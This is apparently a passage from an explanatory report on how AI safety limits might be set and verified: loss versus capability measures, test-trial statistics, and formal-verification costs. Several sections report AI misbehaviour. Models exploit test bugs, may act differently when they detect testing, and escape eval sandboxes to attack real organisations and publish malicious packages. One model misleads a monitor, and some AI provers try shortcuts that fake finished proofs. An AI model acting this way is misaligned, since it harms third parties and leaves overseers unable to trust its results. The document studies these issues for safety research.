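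Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss covers only pretraining, so a developer can make a model far more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its loss.

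He supported this with OpenAI's own models. The table gives the figures IT之家 reported from his article. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models had the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

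Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure once it became a limit, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Flawed scoring rules in reinforcement learning can directly teach a model to pursue a high score, so the limit might encourage the kind of training that is hardest to specify. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's objections, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

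PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said different labs' scores were not directly comparable. Each company tests on its own text and divides it into tokens in its own way, so a score of 0.76 may not mean the same thing at two companies. A shared test text would help, but a company that knew the text could train on very similar text.

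Pachocki had already conceded much of this. His article lists the difficulty of comparison and the neglect of reinforcement learning among the weaknesses of perplexity, and he proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan didn't reject limits, but he preferred a mixture of measures: benchmark indexes, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. The two men's positions are closer than a list of objections suggests, and Kaplan replied less than two weeks into the exchange. The companies also compete, and each could reasonably prefer a measure that suits its own way of training.

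The other half of the proposal has a larger gap. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the plan does not specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki gives one example, a successor to the tools that now monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Kaplan accepts that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but thinks stronger monitoring models could still help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a restricted test environment or tampering with an evaluation.

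A developer can list acts like those in advance and test for them. To turn the list into a milestone, the companies would have to agree on how many such acts a monitor must catch, under what conditions, and how to handle acts nobody thought to list. Until they do, nobody can give a funder a sound estimate of the work needed to pass the first limit.

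## How much testing a safety claim needs

No monitor will catch every escape attempt, so a safety milestone for monitors needs a numerical target, such as fewer than one miss in a million attempts. That target determines the minimum amount of testing, which anyone can calculate without knowing how the monitor works.

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing each trial, independent of the others. Its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials that a system failing at rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the tester needs about 3 ÷ *p* trials, all without a failure.

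If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand trials without a failure therefore support only the claim that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. Supporting a claim of less than one in a million takes about three million such trials. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, so the same claim takes about 4.6 million.

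A system can meet the standard and still fail this test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing all the trials without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants a good chance of passing at the first attempt therefore has to build a system that fails far less often than the claim allows.

### Aircraft and cars

A common requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) nevertheless thought the requirement reasonable. If a system just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in that system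 over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official requirement leaves out software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini rejected that exemption.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a limit ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a single failure at that rate. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and such systems cost so much that testers can rarely run more than ten.

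Road deaths are more common than that, but still too rare for test drives to measure. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support different claims with 95% confidence. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
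|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A known rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. By 2015 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, which was nearly enough for the easiest claim about crashes but only 0.5% of the distance needed for the easiest claim about deaths. Someone who hears that a car has driven a million miles safely therefore learns almost nothing about its risk of fatal crashes, though they do learn something about minor collisions.

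Testing can support modest reliability claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For example, if an emergency shutdown system is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 3,000 demands without a failure, which a simulator might produce in days.

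### After a failure or an update

A test that allows one failure needs more trials. The chance of seeing no more than one failure in *n* trials is about e^(−*np*) × (1 + *np*), and setting this to 0.05 gives *n* = 4.7 ÷ *p*. The required number of trials rises from three million to 4.7 million, or to 6.3 million if two failures are allowed. The tester has to choose the longer test in advance. If the tester stops at three million trials when there are no failures but extends the test to 4.7 million after seeing one, the system has two chances to pass. A system exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

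These figures assume that nobody changes the system. But engineers who find a dangerous fault will fix it, and the fix may introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They saw no way to be confident in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards without trouble, so for a safety-critical system, testing more or less has to start again.

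Repeated fixing also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time the program could then run before failing. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70.

For an AI model, an update can mean more training, which may change behaviour unrelated to the problem it was meant to fix. Anthropic described such a case in a September 2026 report. The company had trained two versions of its model Claude Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting boundaries and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released that version and now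 considers the decision a mistake that probably made the model worse behaved.

A developer that can run 100,000 trials between monthly updates cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000 by testing alone, however many years it continues. To support a stronger claim, it has to justify carrying over evidence from the previous version.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Prior evidence can replace testing, but it has to be about as strong as the testing it replaces. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior evidence counts as a number of failure-free hours, which the tester adds to the hours of the test. A tester with no prior evidence who sees 1,000 failure-free hours should give even odds that the system will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, the tester needs prior evidence worth 999,000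 hours.

A developer's good record is far from enough to support a safety claim. If ten out of ten earlier projects met a very strict standard, and the next project is comparable, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it an 11 in 12 chance of meeting the standard too. That leaves about an 8% chance that it won't, which is far too high for a system that could kill people.

Expert judgment has a similar problem, because a small doubt can outweigh a strong claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to reason cautiously from an expert's uncertain claim about reliability. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses, and nobody knows how often it would fail if the expert is wrong. In the worst case it would always fail, so a cautious regulator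 has to allow for a failure chance of about 1% on the next use.

Simulation can reduce testing much more. For example, a dangerous situation might arise in one use in a thousand, and the safety claim might be that the system fails in fewer than one use in a million. Testing ordinary uses would take three million trials without a failure. If a simulator can produce the dangerous situation on demand, the developer only has to show that the system fails in fewer than one in a thousand of those situations, which takes about 3,000 trials. This thousandfold reduction is valid only if the simulation is accurate, the developer knows how often the situation arises, and failures in all other situations are negligible.

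Running tests faster than real use also helps, mainly with slow systems. A flight control system takes in ten or more inputs every second, so testing it to Butler and Finelli's limit would still take over a million years at a tenth of a second per test. Testing a system that makes one decision a day to the same limit could take about 16 months at that speed. But Butler and Finelli noted that slow systems usually do more computing per decision, and that checking whether an answer is right may take longer than producing it.

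Analysing the design can reduce the number of trials needed if two safeguards fail independently. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand uses and a monitor misses one misbehaviour in a thousand, harm gets through once in a million uses. Checking each one-in-a-thousand rate takes only about 3,000 trials, although the monitor's trials must all be actual misbehaviours. If the monitor instead misses one misbehaviour in ten, harm gets through once in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini cited experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions made failures rarer, but by much less than independence would predict, partly because some inputs were hard for every team.

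Finally, a developer can release the system and watch it. A chatbot with ten million conversations a day goes through three million trials in about seven hours. This is a sensible way to learn about small harms, but the public bears the risk. It does not help with a disaster that must not happen even once, and it comes too late for harms that occur before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that a model could sabotage research or copy itself off company computers while its developer was still training it or using it internally.

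AI developers have a large advantage over aircraft makers because they can cheaply run thousands of copies of a system at once. At a hypothetical price of one cent per short conversation, three million conversations would cost $30,000. At $100 for a task lasting many hours, three million tasks would cost $300 million. Someone also has to judge the results. A person who spent one minute on each of three million results would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 person-years. An AI grader is cheaper, but if it detects only half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many trials with no detected failures to support the same claim.

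### Why AI models need more than the rule suggests

The 3 ÷ *p* rule assumes that test trials are a fair sample of real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that no tester thought of, and the model fails on 1% of those. It then fails once in 10,000 uses, even if it has passed three million tests of other kinds, and more tests of those kinds wouldn't reveal the problem.

All software has this weakness, but a general-purpose model has an unusually wide range of uses. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as testers move from a single model to systems of several agents (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

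Attackers also break the assumption, because they look for inputs on which a system fails. If one random prompt in a million gets past a safeguard, an attacker who tries three million has a 95% chance of finding one. Once the attacker publishes it, anyone can use it, however rarely the safeguard fails on ordinary prompts. Real attackers do better than random guessing, so they need fewer tries. A safety claim about attacks has to include how skilled the attackers are and how long they can keep trying, and testing has to cover that much effort.

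If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, its clean trials are weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests, and an investigator could find that behaviour in the software. A language model may come to behave this way without anyone having planned it.

A model's cheating can also make measurements of its ability unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time, measuring length by how long the task would take a human. The model often exploited bugs in the tests or broke their rules. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

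Even so, METR found the model's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because they might have learned to avoid detection. That possibility is a problem for the counting rule, under which a trial without misbehaviour can only increase confidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, was more positive about current models. He told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that they aren't pursuing any long-term goal beyond the task when they cheat on it.

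An AI model may well be easier to test than an aircraft for frequent, easily recognised failures, because it is easy to copy. Testing for rare and severe failures, which matter most to premise 4, already requires many trials, and there is less reason to trust each one.

### Tests connected to real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test, and had then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

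The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. They were told that this was a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, from a partner company called Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

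"No internet access" is a very clear specification, but neither company had verified it. Neither noticed the connection until the July search. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and a careful engineer could have checked the connection beforehand, so the misconfiguration alone is weak evidence that sound tests take a lot of work.

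Building a test that predicts how a model will behave is harder. Anthropic said that its audits before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Even if all 141,006 runs had been clean, they would have supported only a failure rate below about 1 in 47,000, and only for exercises like those already in the set.

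Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. It is hard to know what these rates mean for real use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and, in every harmful run, the model had correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Using real targets would remove the doubt about whether the model behaves differently when it thinks a situation is fake, but the test itself could then do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems.

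Interpreting the results also took weeks. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way.

The same written reasoning could mislead a second safeguard. When Anthropic ran an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The model's mistake and the monitor's were not independent, so multiplying their failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance that both would fail.

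### Days of testing before release

AI companies do much of their testing themselves, but public information is better on how long they give outsiders to test. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected published access times with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. The table combines some of these times with two press accounts. The earliest entry comes from TechBriefly (2025), which reported testers' recollections of GPT-4, and the latest comes from NPR.

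| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Unnamed testers | Six months |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | 4 working days |

Most of these access times are well below the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. They don't show a steady decline, because the testers were doing different jobs and many access times are not public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI to only five days of access and narrowed its assessment to fit. Apollo Research, another tester, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6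 because developing the experiments would have taken too long.

Short tests can miss things that longer ones find. GPT-4's testers told reporters that they found some worrying abilities only after two months. If that is typical, a tester with a week would probably miss such abilities, although better tools and more experience may have made testers faster since then.

More time would not remove every constraint. Some outside testers share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so they can't run large tests in the days they have. Test materials can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, so 30 could cost $1.5–3 million. If a model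 exploited none of the 30, the result would support only a claim that it can exploit fewer than about one in ten such flaws.

The short deadlines are weak evidence that anyone thinks a week is enough, because outside testing before release is mostly voluntary and testers who object to the terms may lose their access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. Governments can also limit access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK's institute until American officials had tested them.

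Researchers could test outsiders' judgment more directly by asking funders, officials and members of the public how many failure-free trials would justify a claim that a system fails less than once in a million trials. The minimum is about three million at 95% confidence, so researchers could score the answers without waiting for anyone to finish a safe AI system.

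## What mathematical proof costs, and how AI is changing it

Unlike testing, a formal proof can rule out failures on inputs that nobody tried. It shows that a program, or a model of it, meets a written specification for every possible input, and a computer can check each step. Suppose a function is meant to return the larger of two 64-bit numbers. There are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, far too many to test. A proof needs only two cases, one where the first number is at least as large as the second and one where it is smaller.

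A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. For example, the specification for a function meant to return the larger of two 64-bit numbers might require only that the result be at least as large as both inputs. A function that always returns the largest 64-bit number would meet it. The specification should also have required the result to be one of the two inputs, and a proof checker can't detect that omission.

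### The seL4 kernel

The best cost records for a large software proof come from seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, finished proving seL4 correct in July 2009. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, it then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages.

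*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team verified the kernel. The team wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should behave and a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics. They translated the prototype automatically into a detailed design, then wrote the C code by hand. The first stage of the proof showed that the abstract specification allows everything the design can do, and the second showed that the design allows everything the C code can do. So the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids.

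This doesn't make the kernel secure, because the abstract specification might let one program read another's data. The team later spent another 4.1 person-years proving that, on a correctly configured kernel, programs can't change or learn data without permission. This would have taken much longer without the first proof, which let the team work mainly on the abstract specification and carry the results down to the code.

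The 2009 proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. The team had to assume that the start-up code, the assembly code, the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. It later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the machine code matched the C. But the proofs don't model time, so they can't rule out that one program could extract another's secrets by measuring how long an operation takes.

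According to the seL4 project's website, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years. People have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's account of its own product, but the code is public and many organisations use it.

### What the proof cost

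The 2014 paper breaks down the effort.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the two formal specifications | 0.5 |
| First stage of the proof | 8 |
| Second stage of the proof | 3 |
| Tools, libraries and general methods | 9 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Verification took 20.5 person-years, more than nine times the effort of building the kernel. Much of that went into tools and methods that a second project could reuse. The team expected that repeating the work for a similar kernel would take 8 person-years, 6 of them for verification.

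Published costs per line of code differ by a factor of more than five. The first two figures in the table come from Klein's earlier paper, *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*.

| Source | What it counts | Person-years | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | All verification work, including models the team abandoned | 25 | $700 |
| Klein | Verification of this kernel, without the tools | 12 | under $350 |
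| Klein and colleagues | Kernel, proof and tools | 22.7 | $362 |
| Klein and colleagues | Kernel and proof, if repeated | 8 | $127 |

The $700 and $362 figures both cover roughly the whole project, and their person-years differ by only about 10%, so most of the gap must come from the price of a person-year. If both were calculated over 8,700 lines, the first works out to about $244,000 per person-year and the second to about $139,000. If the first was calculated over only the 7,500 verified lines, it works out to $210,000. The often-quoted "under $400" matches the $362 figure, which dates from 2014.

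Toby Murray (2015), who co-wrote the 2014 paper, recommended it on the project's mailing list as the authoritative source. But its figures for the original proof are rough estimates, because the team started counting hours carefully only in later work.

The usual comparison is with Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. By an industry rule of thumb, certification at the second-highest level costs $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million for a kernel of this size. Proof cost a little more than a third as much. Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because certification involves more than verification and mostly concerns security.

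Even insiders once got the cost of certification wrong by a factor of ten. In the talk *Operating System Verification for Real Use*, Heiser (2008) put it at $10,000 per line, and the team's 2009 paper gave the same figure. The 2014 paper calls it an embarrassing typo. A funder who relied on it would have thought proof was about 28 times cheaper than certification.

### The team's first estimate

The seL4 team's first estimate of the total effort was much better. *OS Verification -- Now!* (Tuch, Klein and Heiser, 2005) estimated that fully verifying the team's existing kernel, L4, would take about 20 person-years, including the tools. By the 2014 figures, verification took 20.5 person-years, an overrun of 2.5%. By Klein's figure of 25 person-years, the overrun was 25%, still below the roughly 30% typical of ordinary software. This counts against premise 3, since verification is one of the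 two activities that estimators supposedly misjudge worst.

The team had already spent 1.5 person-years on a pilot, verifying a simplified version of the most complex part of L4, which was about 5% of the code. Scaling that up by code size would have given an estimate of 30 person-years, but the pilot included the time spent finding a method. The pilot gave the team a timed record of closely similar work, which most people estimating a new kind of project don't have.

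Two facts limit what we can conclude from this success. First, the team went on to verify a new kernel that it had designed partly to make the proof easier, so the estimate and the outcome are for different kernels. Second, seL4 is well known because it worked. Heiser lists three earlier attempts. One completed about 20% of its proofs about the code, another completed none, and the third completed its proof, but for a minimal kernel with very basic services.

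The schedule estimate was less accurate than the effort estimate. In July 2008 Heiser expected the proof to be finished by December, five months later, but it took twelve months.

### Predicting effort from the specification

In the later paper *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues looked for early signs of how much work a proof will need. In the seL4 records, they found that operations with longer specifications had proportionally longer code, and longer proofs took proportionally more person-weeks. But the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved, measured by the number of definitions the statement depends on. If one statement depends on twice as many definitions as another, its proof will tend to be four times as long.

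This matters when estimating a large project from a small one. The proofs about seL4 itself took 11 person-years. For a system ten times the size, the estimate is 110 person-years if effort grows in proportion to size, and 1,100 if it grows with the square of size. The true figure probably lies between them, because the squared relationship held for individual statements, and engineers can prove the parts of a well-divided system separately. Klein thought ordinary applications would be easier to divide than a microkernel, whose parts depend heavily on one another.

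The relationship is a weak basis for a budget. The multiplier varied widely between projects. In an archive of about 200 sets of proofs, a squared relationship fitted well in only about 50, though software proofs were well represented among those. It also fitted best after the researchers left out definitions that the finished proof never used, and a forecaster would have to guess which those would be.

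The researchers took a standard measure of a program's functions from the user manual, but it poorly predicted how much code each operation needed. A useful prediction therefore seems to require a formal specification, but funders usually have to set a budget before anyone has written one. The researchers add that no method can work for every case. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one line to state, but mathematicians needed more than three centuries to prove it.

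### Proofs written by AI

These records all describe proofs that people wrote by hand. AI models can now write many of them. The table gives some recent results, which come from different tasks and so don't form a single trend.

| Work | What the AI had to prove | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Systems from 2019 to 2026, as Kan and colleagues list them | Theorems from existing software and mathematics projects | 12–48% |
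| *VeruSAGE-Bench* | Tasks in systems software, with helper results supplied | 92% |
| *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* | Theorems from the seL4 proof | 52% |
| Kan and colleagues | 4,257 lemmas about concurrent programs | 100% |

A lemma is a smaller result that a larger proof relies on. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, removed the proof of every lemma in the four core parts of Iris, a widely used framework for reasoning about programs that share memory, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones. A checking program tested each attempt. When a step failed, it returned the line, the error and what was left to prove, and the model could retry up to 30 times. The model proved 79% of the lemmas at the first attempt and all of them within about 380 hours of model time. An expert who averaged an hour per lemma would have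 needed about two and a half years, and the hardest lemmas can take an expert days.

A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, but a model can still try shortcuts that avoid proving the intended result. The researchers had to block edits that marked a proof as finished without proving anything, or that added an assumption equivalent to the result. They also cut off the model's internet access. Iris is public, so the model may have been trained on the original proofs, but its own proofs differed from them except in trivial one-line cases.

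The main limitation is that human experts had already divided the work into 4,257 manageable statements. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested how much this kind of help matters. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to find the helper lemmas itself, its success rate fell from 92% to 87%, and the average cost of a task rose from about $14 to $52. On the project with the longest chains of lemmas, it solved only 41% of tasks, at $96 each. The 52% result for seL4 in the table comes from *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), which also compares its system with an earlier one that proved 27% of a different sample of seL4 theorems.

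High success rates on separate theorems can also mislead, because a system with one missing proof isn't verified. If a program has 50 requirements and an AI model has an independent 98% chance of proving each, the model has a 36% chance of proving them all. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build whole verified programs, counts only complete solutions for this reason. It also notes that easy requirements can inflate a partial score, and that an unproved requirement may mean the code is wrong.

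AI agents are now working on whole systems, though. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes many Claude agents working in parallel to verify a small operating-system kernel. The researchers don't fully trust most of the specifications of individual functions. If two of these specifications conflict, the proof checker rejects the theorem about the whole kernel, so the team can concentrate on whether that theorem is the right one.

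*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the clearest figure for savings. AI agents wrote and verified security software, including encryption code, with a supervision cost roughly 20 to 40 times lower than that of comparable verification by hand. For most of this software, the proofs showed only the absence of run-time errors, such as reading outside the permitted memory, which is a much weaker property than the one the seL4 team proved.

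An estimate based on seL4 could now be far too high. The seL4 team expected that repeating the verification would take 6 person-years. Suppose that writing the specifications still takes 0.5 of these and that AI cuts the other 5.5 by a factor of 30. The total falls to about 0.7 person-years, and writing specifications rises from 8% of the work to nearly three quarters. The original figure of 20.5 person-years would then be about 30 times too high. A factor of 30 may be too optimistic for proofs as deep as seL4's, but a funder who knows only the old figures could greatly overestimate the work, whereas the usual claim is that outsiders underestimate it.

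### The 2026 mathematics proofs

AI-written mathematical proofs are now much longer than seL4's. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The non-profit that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day. AI agents at the start-up Axiom Math have also converted the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page mathematics reference work, into about 16 million lines of checked code, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

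The seL4 team wrote 200,000 lines of proof in 11 person-years, not counting tools. At that rate, 17 million lines would take more than 900 person-years. This comparison overstates how much effort AI saves, because the languages differ and AI-written proofs tend to be wordier, but it shows that the length of a proof is no longer a good guide to the effort it took.

The Riemann hypothesis is close to the best case for AI, however, because it can be specified in one sentence whose meaning mathematicians have agreed on for more than a century. Software is harder to specify. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to define how an application should behave before an AI system can prove that it does, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

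### What remains expensive

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) argues that engineers will no longer need to read the code or the proof, only the specification, which might be 25 lines long. That may be realistic for a small component, but seL4's abstract specification was about 3,500 lines in 2008, so checking it was a substantial job in itself.

The seL4 team spent half a person-year writing specifications, but the specifications probably took more work than that. The first stage of the proof, which took 8 person-years, led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the design. About half of these changes related to bugs, so the team was still correcting its specifications during that stage. AI can now find conflicts between a specification and a design with less effort, but someone still has to decide which is wrong.

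The team could make those decisions because it knew what a kernel is for. In the pilot, a final-year undergraduate formalised most of L4's manual. The manual was unusually detailed but still ambiguous in many places, so the student sometimes had to ask the kernel's designers what they intended. Nobody could do the same for a language model, because its developers didn't write its behaviour.

Some faults can only be found outside the proof. Philipp's prover missed some defects in the security software, and he had to resolve them by comparing the software's output with known answers, running it with other software, or using human review.

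Modelling the world outside the program is also slow. In an abstract for the annual seL4 summit, Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney writes that datasheets for hardware devices are often wrong or incomplete (seL4, 2026). Software proved correct against a faulty datasheet can still fail on the real device. His team instead derives specifications from the hardware designs, but this method can't be used for a hospital or a financial market because nobody has a design document for either.

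### Proofs about neural networks

Proofs about a neural network are hard even when the specification is simple. Many networks consist of units that pass on their input if it is positive (on) and output zero otherwise (off). If it is known which units are on, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. But a network with *n* such units can have up to 2^*n* combinations of on and off, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10^90.

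In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their tool, Reluplex, ruled out many combinations at once and verified properties of experimental 300-unit networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Later tools can handle much larger networks that classify images. They usually prove that small changes to a particular image won't change its label, so each new image requires a separate proof.

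Large language models are much bigger still, and their most important safety properties have no agreed mathematical definition. An engineer can define a small change to an image by limiting how much each pixel may vary, but no similar definition exists for misleading a user or helping someone build a weapon. Better AI provers could find proofs faster, but someone would still have to state mathematically what should be proved.

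### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a way to get guarantees without fully understanding the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million per year.

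For an AI system that plans the flow of power through an electricity grid, the world model would describe how the lines and generators respond, and the specification might limit the load on each line. The AI system would have to supply a proof with every plan, and a small checking program would reject any plan without a valid one. If no plan passed in time, a simple backup controller would take over. Nobody would have to prove anything about the neural network, because it could act only through plans that had passed the check.

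Critics object most strongly to the world model. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself, and that the threats people fear most are too complicated to model well. For example, proving that an AI system's advice on biology could never help cause an epidemic would require modeling both biology and what people might do with the advice.

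Supporters reply that a model can be useful without predicting everything. It can include a range of possibilities, and the proof can cover the worst of them. Operators can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup controller if the two diverge. Klein and colleagues pointed out that testing also depends on assumptions, since testers have to assume that their test inputs are like real ones.

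These replies are convincing for the power grid, where engineers already have good models, but much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant. A model broad enough to cover everything that could follow from a conversation would probably allow so many bad outcomes that no useful answer could pass verification. Sceptics also doubt that companies would accept the delay and loss of usefulness. ARIA, a British research agency that funded work on the approach, later changed its plans.

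If AI systems write the formal model and the specification, they could leave out a crucial condition, whether because of bad aims or a recurring error, and the proof would still pass. People would have to check both, and AI hasn't yet made that expert work cheap.

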